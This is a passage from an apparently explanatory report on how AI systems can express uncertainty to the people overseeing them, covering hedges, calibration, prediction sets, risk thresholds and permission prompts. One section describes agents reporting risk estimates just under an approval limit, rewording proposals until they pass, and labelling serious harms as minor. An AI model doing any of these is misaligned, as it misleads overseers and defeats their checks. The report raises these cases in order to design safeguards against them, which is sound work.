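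In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept the AI's latest move or step in, for example by undoing it. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. One group saw the AI's original message, and a second saw a message that also described the chosen piece precisely. For two more groups, the researchers added hedges to some of these descriptions. In one group, they used the known answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In the other, they added hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high. The last group saw the original message and the board.

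| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, hedges from the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original message, people accepted correct and wrong moves equally often. A precise description, which added about five words, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of correct moves unchanged. The AI sounded no less confident, but people could reject more wrong moves because they could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. An agent that writes "this deletes 4,000 files in the folder named backups" gives an overseer a similar chance to notice a mistake.

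Hedges on wrong moves helped further, and people who saw them did about as well as those who could see the board. But no real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, people judged the AI to be just as unsure but were much worse at telling correct moves from wrong ones. The gap was also smaller than with the description alone, but not statistically significantly so.

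These hedges did badly because they were hardly better than random. Of the moves they marked, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Wrong moves without a hedge were accepted slightly more often, 62% of the time instead of 56%, perhaps because people took a missing hedge as a good sign, although the rise could be chance.

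The AI in the recordings was GPT-4.1, but Poelitz and colleagues found related problems in newer models on the same task. With similar-looking pieces added, these models made mistakes much more often but reported barely more uncertainty. They also seldom asked which piece the person meant, and GPT-5.5 did so after about 6% of instructions. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models' failure to express uncertainty could lead people to rely on wrong answers.

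The experiment measured what people said they would do about recorded moves. An overseer who could question the AI might do better. Still, a company that wants its agent to hedge should first test whether the agent is more uncertain when it makes mistakes, because people will respond to the hedges either way.

### Confidence that fits with the overseer's own

Even a well-calibrated percentage can mislead someone who combines it with their own judgment. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act when either their own confidence or the AI's goes up. They prove that, in some situations, nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

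For example, suppose an AI rates 200 scripts without knowing which server each will run on. It gives 60% to scripts with unusual commands and 80% to scripts with standard ones. The overseer worries about many of the unusual scripts, and about standard scripts that will run on an old server where standard commands often fail.

| | AI says 60% safe | AI says 80% safe |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer worried | 25 of 50 safe (50%) | 6 of 20 safe (30%) |
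| Overseer not worried | 35 of 50 safe (70%) | 74 of 80 safe (92.5%) |
| All scripts | 60 of 100 safe | 80 of 100 safe |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. But when the overseer is worried, a script that the AI rates at 80% is more likely to be harmful than one it rates at 60%. If a safe script gains $3,000 and a harmful one loses $2,000, approval is worthwhile when the chance of safety is above 40%. A worried overseer should therefore approve the scripts rated 60% and reject those rated 80%, for a gain of $25,000, though few people would think of doing that. Approving all the worrying scripts gains $15,000, and rejecting them all gains nothing.

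Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence "human-aligned" if such reversals never occur (this is a narrower idea than the alignment of AI systems with people's intentions). If b is the AI's confidence that an action is safe and h is the person's, the condition is:

P(safe | b, h) ≤ P(safe | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

If the person and the AI are each at least as confident about one action as about another, the first action must be at least as likely to be safe. The table breaks this condition by 20 percentage points. When the condition holds, a person can make the best possible decisions by becoming more willing to act as their own confidence or the AI's rises.

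One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. For a worried overseer, the display would replace the AI's 60% with 50% and its 80% with 30%. The overseer would have to state their confidence before seeing the number, and the system would need enough past outcomes at each confidence level, which take a long time to collect when harm is rare. If the overseer then lowered the corrected number further, they would be counting their worry twice.

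The theory treats everything the person knows as a single level of confidence. An overseer who remembers why a script is worrying could do better by approving the unusual scripts and rejecting those bound for the old server. The problem is worst for an overseer who has only a vague sense that something is wrong.

Data from an earlier set of experiments fit the theory. In four tasks, including spotting sarcasm and recognising cities, people said how confident they were before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The reversals were rarest in the city task, the only one in which people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone. But the tasks differed in other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

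*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea more directly in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Four groups of about 100 people each played 24 rounds, and another 302 people supplied data for recalibrating the AI.

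The AI's probabilities were equally well calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied which cards people saw. Each AI probability went with two piles, one redder than the AI's number implied and one less red. For one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that the redder pile tended to look less red. This often gave people the wrong impression of whether a pile was more or less red than the AI's number implied, and the largest reversal was 20 percentage points. In the two better-aligned groups, the largest reversals were 6 and 10 points.

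When their first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The fourth group saw the same misleading cards, but with AI probabilities recalibrated for each level of the person's confidence. The recalibration reduced the largest reversal from 20 points to 12, but people made the best final guess only about 2 points more often.

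The large difference between the groups does not clearly support the theory. The worst-aligned group also had the most misleading cards, although the researchers tried to allow for this by comparing people whose first guesses were equally good. The best result someone could reach by consistently following both confidence levels was also almost the same in every group, so the limit in the theory explains little of the difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point instead to how often the AI disagreed with people's first guesses. It disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave people more chances to correct a mistake but also led some to abandon a good guess.

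## Ranges, charts and sets of possible answers

Suppose an AI system advises a farming region to release a foreign insect that eats a crop pest, and puts the chance of lasting damage at "between 1% and 20%". Nobody has records of a thousand similar releases, and the outcome depends on what the insect does over decades. The range shows the person overseeing the system that the evidence can't narrow the risk any further. Charts of possible outcomes and lists of possible answers also show several possibilities instead of one number.

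### What "between 1% and 20%" means

The two ends might be the lowest and highest estimates from several models of the insect's spread. They might also mark an interval that the system expects to contain the true risk nine times out of ten, which leaves a chance that the risk is above 20%. In the theory of imprecise probability, the range is the whole belief, and no number inside it has better support than the others. The theory defines the ends through bets, so someone with this belief would pay up to 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the insect does damage, would sell such a ticket for 20 cents or more, and would do neither at prices in between.

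If the release gains $1 million when it goes well and loses $9 million when it does damage, the break-even probability of damage is 10%. Whether to release then depends on which part of the range the overseer uses.

| Part of the range | Risk | Average result of approving |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1% | +$900,000 |
| Middle by ratio (about 4.5 times the low end) | 4.5% | +$550,000 |
| Halfway point | 10.5% | −$50,000 |
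| High end | 20% | −$1 million |

As with the printed ranges for words such as "unlikely", the exact risk doesn't matter if the break-even point lies outside the range. If the range includes it, more research could change the decision. If there is no time for research, a cautious overseer can compare each option's worst average result and reject the release. But an overseer who always uses the high end will reject almost any plan whose effects are poorly understood. A more timid adviser might also have written "0.1% to 40%" on the same evidence, so the system should report how it chose the ends of the range.

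Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others, especially those who are good with numbers, think the middle values are more likely. Adding a best estimate to the range made more people favour the middle. That helps if the system has a best estimate, but misleads readers if the evidence doesn't favour the middle.

Giving a range seems to reduce trust very little. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people noticed when a figure was uncertain but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

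Showing uncertainty can still make people less sure of their own decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users of a nurse-scheduling prototype felt less confident in their decisions when its forecasts showed uncertainty. Adding the record of past forecasts did not significantly restore their confidence. But confidence was not significantly linked to how well they did the task, so the loss of confidence does not mean they made worse decisions.

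### Icon arrays, dotplots and animated outcomes

An icon array is a chart that shows a probability as a grid of identical symbols, with some coloured in, so that readers can count them. A 1% risk might appear as 10 red squares in a grid of 1,000. Natural frequencies give the same counts in words.

A quantile dotplot shows the whole spread of possible values for a quantity, such as how long a database move will keep a website offline. To make one with 20 dots, the system divides its forecast into 20 equally likely parts and places a dot at the middle value of each, stacking dots that fall close together. Each dot stands for a 5% chance, so if 3 dots lie beyond two hours, the chance of more than two hours offline is about 15%. Kay and colleagues (2016) tested dotplots of bus arrival times and found that people's probability estimates varied less than with smooth curves.

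Hypothetical outcome plots are animations that show one possible result at a time, each drawn at random from the forecast. If the forecast is for how long a website will be down, a viewer might see 40 minutes, then 65, then 50. According to *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025), earlier work found that these plots help people reason about probabilities because they present them as frequencies.

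Dotplots and animations both have trouble with rare harms. In a 20-dot plot, each dot stands for 5%, so the plot can't show whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%. Showing a 0.1% risk as one dot takes 1,000 dots. Someone who watches 20 outcomes in an animation has an 82% chance of never seeing a harm with a 1% probability, and may conclude that the action is safe. When Wu and colleagues re-examined Kale and colleagues' fantasy sports experiment, people's stated probabilities reflected the most information with dotplots and the least with animations, possibly because people often stopped watching early.

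### Scoring a format against a rational reader

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested whether people make better decisions when a forecast shows its uncertainty. Participants managed a road company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Those who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast salted when they should, and held off when they should, more often than those who saw only the expected temperature. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants grew reluctant to act on them, but less so if they had seen the uncertainty.

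A result like this shows that one format beat another, but not how much of the possible benefit people got. Wu and colleagues measure that by working out what a perfectly rational reader would earn with and without the display. The reader without it still knows how often each outcome occurs overall. The share of the benefit that people capture is then:

share captured = (people's result − best result without the display) / (best result with the display − best result without it)

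In the parking-lot example near the start of this report, a rational person loses 7.96 points a night without seeing the forecast's spread and 5.69 with it, so seeing the spread saves 2.27 points. If people who see a dotplot lose 6.40 points on average, they gain 1.56 of those 2.27 points, or 69%. If they lose 8.50, they would have done better to ignore the chart and never salt.

This benchmark changes how to interpret an influential experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in which people used various displays of a bus's likely arrival time to decide when to leave for the stop. They earned coins for time spent before going to the stop and at their destination, lost coins for waiting, and had to take a later bus if they missed the first. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that with a 50-dot plot, half of all decisions would earn more than 95% of the best possible result, and about 80%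 would earn more than 90%.

Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left after the same well-chosen delay would earn 90% to 96% of the best result, depending on the scenario. Using the display perfectly would have raised people's pay by only about 2% to 7%, so they had little reason to study it.

The ranking of the formats also changed. Fernandes and colleagues had ranked the 50-dot plot first, based on each person's last decision. When Wu and colleagues used all 40 decisions, a sentence giving a single time and a probability, such as an 85% chance that the bus comes at 8:10 or later, ranked first in all three scenarios. The 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth out of ten. The order remains uncertain because Wu and colleagues used a different statistical model and could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs. People who saw a plain range had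 the most trouble turning it into a good departure time, and in one scenario they did slightly worse than someone who ignored the display.

### How to build a prediction set

When an overseer has to choose among several answers, the AI can list the plausible ones. For example, an AI that gives each possible cause of a server failure a probability could list only the plausible causes. A prediction set is a list built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction.

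1. Collect 99 past failures with known causes that the AI did not see in training.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the AI gave to the true cause from 1. This is the error score, which is high when the AI thought the true cause unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new failure, work out the same score for every possible cause and list each one that scores 0.85 or less. These are the causes to which the AI gives at least 15%.

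If the AI gives 48% to a full disk, 31% to an expired certificate, 17% to a faulty update and 4% to a network fault, the list contains the first three. If it gives 97% to a full disk, the list contains only that cause. The list is therefore longer when the AI is less certain.

The method works because, if the new failure is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the true cause is on the list. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor AI will produce long lists. The method can fail if new failures differ from the old ones, for example after the company changes its software.

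### An average, not a promise about this case

The 90% is an average over many cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. Suppose the list contains the true cause in 95% of 900 routine failures but in only 45% of 100 unusual ones. The overall rate is (855 + 45) / 1,000, or 90%. An engineer who faces an unusual failure and trusts the 90% will be far too confident that the list contains the true cause. Setting a separate cut-off for each kind of failure fixes this, but only if the company has identified that kind in advance and has enough past cases of it.

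The rate also depends on which past cases the company happened to collect. With 99 cases, the long-run rate for a particular cut-off typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Four times as many cases would halve that difference.

A set also doesn't show which of its answers is most likely. Suppose half of all server failures come from a full disk, a third from an expired certificate and a sixth from a faulty update, and a 95% set lists only the certificate and the update. One engineer might divide the 95% between them in the usual ratio of two to one, which gives 63% and 32% and leaves 5% for the disk. Another might give each 50% and ignore the disk. The right probabilities depend on how often each cause turned out to be the real one when the AI gave this same list before, which the engineers can't learn from the list. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single way of using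 a set is best for someone who wants the best average result. For someone who wants to limit the worst result and knows only the set, the best way is to treat the listed answers as the only possibilities and choose the action whose worst outcome among them is least bad.

That rule is dangerous when harm is rare. Suppose the possible answers are "harmless" and "harmful", the cut-off is again 0.85, and the AI gives an action a 5% chance of harm. "Harmful" scores 0.95, so the set contains only "harmless". If the action gains $1,000 when harmless and loses $199,000 when harmful, approving it loses $9,000 on average. A stricter target needs more past cases. With only 99, any target above 99% forces the method to list every answer every time. The overseer needs the probability itself for decisions like this one.

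### When sets help people and when they don't

Sets can help when people must pick one answer from many. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the three-answer lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

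People were more accurate with the sets than with the fixed lists in all three tasks. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and the advantage was greatest when a set contained only one answer. In the emotion task, people were right 59% of the time with the sets and 55% with the fixed lists, but the AI's first choice was right 67% of the time. The AI alone was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names. Sets did not consistently save time.

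Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found more mixed results when 600 people labeled images with a choice of 1,000 labels. Participants saw no AI advice, the AI's top answer or top ten answers with confidence scores, or a prediction set without scores. Some images had heavy blur, frost or snow added. The table gives the estimated accuracy for four kinds of image.

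| Images | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, about 8 labels in the set | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, easy | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, about 30 labels in the set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, about 91 labels in the set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy images, the AI's top answer was right, so a set only added wrong answers to choose from. On hard distorted images, the top answer was nearly always wrong, and people did much better with sets than with the other displays. But when the sets had about 91 labels, people did just as well without the AI. Long sets also hurt accuracy on hard ordinary images, where it fell to 53% when the sets averaged about 52 labels, although those images were probably harder too. The sets for hard distorted images still contained the right label nine times out of ten, which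 the method does not guarantee for images unlike the ones used to set the cut-off. Sets that missed the right label more often would presumably have helped less.

A set of possible answers doesn't rank them. Adding a score to each answer does, but the format of the score can mislead people. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested 104 people who chose replies to customer emails. An AI ranked eight prepared replies and showed either a decimal score or a traffic light beside each. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

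| Scores of the top two replies | Their traffic lights | Right with scores | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply, while two yellow lights may have led them to read both. Two emails are too few to confirm this, since one may have been harder. People also did better with the numbers on a third email, and the researchers could not explain why. People found the two formats about equally demanding.

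### Requiring people to choose from the list

An AI's set of possible answers can either advise people or limit what they may choose. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) compared the two, using 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also answer "Other" and pick something else.

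Choosing an answer outside the list helps only when the list omits the right answer, and people have trouble telling when it does. If a list omits the right answer 10% of the time and someone chooses an answer outside it 15% of the time, the right answer is on the list in at least a third of the cases where they choose outside it.

The restriction prevents people who would have been right on their own from giving the right answer when it is not on the list. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen level. They found a trade-off between avoiding these cases and raising average accuracy.

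A later experiment restricted actions instead of answers. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they chose which burning patch of forest to deal with next. An AI scored every option from 0 to 1, and people could choose only those that scored close enough to the best one. A setting controlled how close, from 0, where people could do little except follow the AI, to 1, where they could choose anything. The researchers searched for the setting that gave the best results. The AI alone did far better than people alone, but people with the narrowed choices did best, beating people alone by about 30% and the AI alone by over 2%.

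These lists are not guaranteed to contain the best action, and finding the right setting took thousands of games in which mistakes did no harm. When an agent has several possible plans, a company could likewise show the overseer only the better ones. But the list can leave out the option of doing nothing, and an overseer who must choose from it could then no longer reject every plan. The company would have to include that option in every list, whatever score the AI gives it.

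## Setting the decision rule before seeing the estimate

With the displays described so far, the overseer has to weigh the risk against the stakes when deciding whether to approve an action. A company can instead set limits in advance. The overseer first states how large a loss each kind of harm would cause, a rule converts each loss into a maximum acceptable probability, and software compares the AI's estimate with that limit. An overseer who would have treated both 0.1% and 0.9% as zero no longer has to distinguish between them.

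### A limit for each kind of harm

Suppose an agent's routine actions each gain $1,000 when they work. The limit for each kind of harm is the break-even probability, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The last column shows the agent's estimates for a proposal to move customer records to a new server.

| Severity | Example | Loss | Maximum acceptable probability | Estimate for this proposal |
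|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Staff lose a day's work | $9,000 | 10% | 6% |
| Serious | Customer records disappear for good | $199,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Severe | Records leak and customers sue | $9,999,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Every estimate is below its limit, but the overseer should still reject the proposal. If at most one of these harms can happen, approval loses $300 on average, because the risks use up 60%, 60% and 10% of their limits, or 130% in total. Writing p for each estimate and m for each maximum, the rule should be to approve only if:

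p₁/m₁ + p₂/m₂ + p₃/m₃ < 1

Regulators have to allow for this too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

The limits also depend on the gain. If an action gains $10,000, the limit for serious harm rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%, so the overseer has to state the gain as well as the losses.

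Some industries use two limits for the same harm. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An overseer could also set two limits and require someone to investigate before the action goes ahead if the risk falls between them.

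### Applying the stakes after training

A company could instead build the losses into the AI by training it to treat a missed harm as much worse than a false alarm. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares the two approaches mathematically. With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $199,000, the training would give each harmful example 199 times the weight of a harmless one. If q is the true probability of harm, the model's best answer is then:

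reported score = 199q / (199q + 1 − q)

A true risk of 0.1% becomes a score of 17%, 0.5% becomes 50%, and 1% becomes 67%. Rejecting every score above 50% leads to the same decisions as rejecting every true risk above 0.5%. But an overseer who reads the 67% as the probability of harm will think the risk is about 67 times higher than it is.

The two approaches stop being equivalent when the weights change what the model learns. Training usually includes penalties on complexity, which pull predictions towards the middle of the scale. Gans argues that a model trained with weights may therefore give a safer action and a riskier one nearly the same score, and that no threshold applied afterwards can separate them.

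Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training for accurate probabilities and applying the losses afterwards does at least as well as weighting the training by the losses, whatever the losses are. The proof relies on the fact that finer distinctions between cases can't hurt someone who acts on them correctly, since that person can ignore them. One condition is that weighting reduces the reward for learning such distinctions, and Gans notes that some common weightings may not meet it. Keeping the losses out of training also makes them easy to change. If the company decides that losing customer records would cost twice as much, it can lower the limit to 0.25% without retraining the model.

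The proof also assumes that people can apply the threshold correctly and without effort. When using a probability takes attention, Gans shows that the weighted model is better if:

price of attention × information the reader is spared > value lost through worse decisions

For example, if weighting reduces the value of each decision by $20 but saves the reader $30 worth of attention, the company gains $10 per decision. But a designer can often save the same attention by training the model without weights and showing people simple risk categories or recommendations. With a limit set in advance, for instance, the AI supplies an accurate probability and the overseer sees only whether it is within the limit.

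### Dividing cases between people and the AI

Once software compares each estimate with a limit, a person no longer has to look at every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested which cases people should handle. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, each shown with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. People could search the web, and they earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they gave.

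People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They were more accurate than the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where following the AI would be no better than guessing, they were right 62% of the time. Below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. Moehring says in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

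The researchers used these results to design a second experiment, in which 2,000 other people each judged statements under five arrangements. The table also shows results for the AI working alone, for comparison.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
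| People | One of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the average for the statements left to people | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | None |

Dividing the statements gave better results than leaving them all to the AI or to people who could see its probability, and it more than halved the human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its probability gave people little information. Even a statistical method that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's reached only 75.3%. But when a person has to make every decision, for example because the law requires it, the AI's probability is clearly useful, and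 showing it as one of three levels works as well as showing the exact figure.

People did badly on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In a weighted formula like the one used for the radiologists, they gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8, when both should have been 1. The radiologists' main fault was giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. A company would have to test its own overseers to learn which fault they have.

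People can add less when the AI is more accurate. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would be right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best division of the work would give people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy only to 86.7%, while having a person make every decision after seeing Sol's probability would lower it to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would do as well on statements that leave Sol unsure as on those that left GPT-4o unsure, but the ones that leave Sol unsure may be harder. Sol is also probably more accurate than these estimates, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

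The experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally, so the cases worth giving to people were those near 50%. When the break-even risk is 0.5%, the close decisions are those near 0.5%, which would have counted as a very confident estimate in the experiment. An automatic permission check might approve actions with an estimated risk below 0.1%, reject those above 2% and send the rest to an overseer. The company would still need to record outcomes to see whether people judge those cases better than the AI.

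### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

AI developers face a similar decision when they consider releasing a new model. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should set risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a developer might rule out any release that would raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Aviation already has such limits. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

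Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Tests can measure a capability more reliably than a risk, but a capability shows only that harm is possible. The probability of harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

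Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit on the risk itself. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The same limit can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that money for safety goes where it reduces harm most. Companies also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

But they think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on risk thresholds alone. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose a maximum risk, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and work out which capabilities would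 push the risk above the maximum without more safeguards. Crossing a risk threshold could also trigger further tests or a report to the board or regulator, without automatically stopping the release.

The same caution applies to the overseer's table. A company with records of thousands of actions can estimate the risk of minor harm fairly well. But by the rule of thumb given earlier, it would need records of about 30,000 actions with no severe harm to show that the risk of such harm is probably below 0.01%.

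Few developers have adopted the idea. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found none that stated an acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports that capability thresholds remain the usual approach.

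According to that review, another problem is that many developers measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, ten models could each add 1 percentage point of risk and stay under a 2-point limit, while total risk rises by 10 points.

So far, laws have let AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them to define measurable risk levels based on capabilities before they assess a model, but lets them choose which levels are acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate those policies. Stelling and colleagues note that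 it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague policy is presumably harder to violate.

### Estimates that fall just under the limit

Anyone who knows the limit when making an estimate has a reason to aim just below it. If the limit is 0.5% and an agent earns rewards only for actions that go ahead, it does better by reporting 0.49% than an honest 0.6%. Koessler and colleagues raise the same concern about companies, which could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the result they want. They suggest having regulators or outside experts check the estimates, or dividing a risk into steps and giving each step to different assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another how much it helps with releasing it, so neither would control the final figure.

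Approved estimates can also be too low without any dishonesty. Suppose an action's true risk is 0.8%, and the AI is equally likely to estimate it at 0.4% or 1.2%, so its estimates are right on average. If the agent keeps rewording its proposal until the estimate passes, the action will eventually go ahead with a stated risk of 0.4%, and each such approval loses $600 on average. Averaging the estimates for all versions of the proposal, including the rejected ones, would largely prevent this.

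A company can look for estimates that cluster just under the limit. If 300 fall between 0.4% and 0.5% and only 20 between 0.5% and 0.6%, the limit is probably affecting them. The estimates may still be accurate, since agents might have added backups until the risk was low enough. Outcomes are little help in checking this, because 300 actions with a true risk of 0.45% would cause one or two harms on average, and 300 at 0.8% would cause two or three.

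Hiding the limit may not help for long, because an agent can learn it by seeing which proposals pass. It is safer to get the estimate from a separate system that developers reward only for accuracy. The overseer should also decide how severe each harm is, since an agent could otherwise raise its limit from 0.5% to 10% by labeling a serious harm as minor.

### Disagreement about losses

The limits are less objective than they look because they depend on losses that people value differently. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting an acceptable risk involves judging what a human life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

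An overseer who leaves the losses unstated still makes these judgments. Someone who knowingly accepts a 0.5% risk of harm for a $1,000 gain is acting as if the harm would cost no more than $199,000. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated limit makes it easier to see when a company later weakens its standards.

People also don't need to agree on an exact figure. If one manager puts a loss at $99,000 and another at $399,000, their limits are 1% and 0.25%. Both would approve an action with a 0.1% risk and reject one with a 2% risk, so they only need to settle their disagreement if the estimate falls between 0.25% and 1%.

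*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that cost-benefit analysis deals poorly with unquantifiable harms and with effects on the public good. Who bears the harm also matters. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for risks to places such as schools and hospitals. A company could likewise set lower limits for actions that might harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

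### When the estimate answers the wrong question

An overseer who sees only "within limits" can't tell which harms the AI considered. Suppose an agent plans to run a script that tidies a customer database, and it estimates a 0.1% chance of deleting records. The script will also email every customer whose record changes, but the table of harms doesn't include unwanted emails. Even if the estimate and the arithmetic are correct, running the script could be a mistake that anyone who read it would have caught. Company policies have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve committed the company to a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

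The company can show the overseer the verdict, the proposal, the harms considered and the assumed losses, and let the overseer stop the action. This brings back some of the human error that the rule was meant to remove, as when the fact-checkers lowered accuracy by overriding a confident AI. But a needless stop gives up only $1,000, so if the possible loss is $199,000, stops are worthwhile as long as more than one in 200 prevents harm. Approving an action that the rule has rejected is much riskier, so the company could require a second person to agree.

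The overseer also has to keep reading the proposals. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Overseers who see "within limits" hundreds of times in a row may start to skip the details too. The system could show the proposal first and reveal the verdict only after the overseer has written down what could go wrong, though the experiment did not test this.

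## What people approve when AI agents ask permission

Rules set in advance still leave some actions for a person to decide. For these, an AI agent usually shows a permission prompt, which pauses its work until the user allows or rejects the next step. Many people approve these prompts without reading them closely, so they may overlook a probability in the prompt rather than misread it.

### What the prompts show

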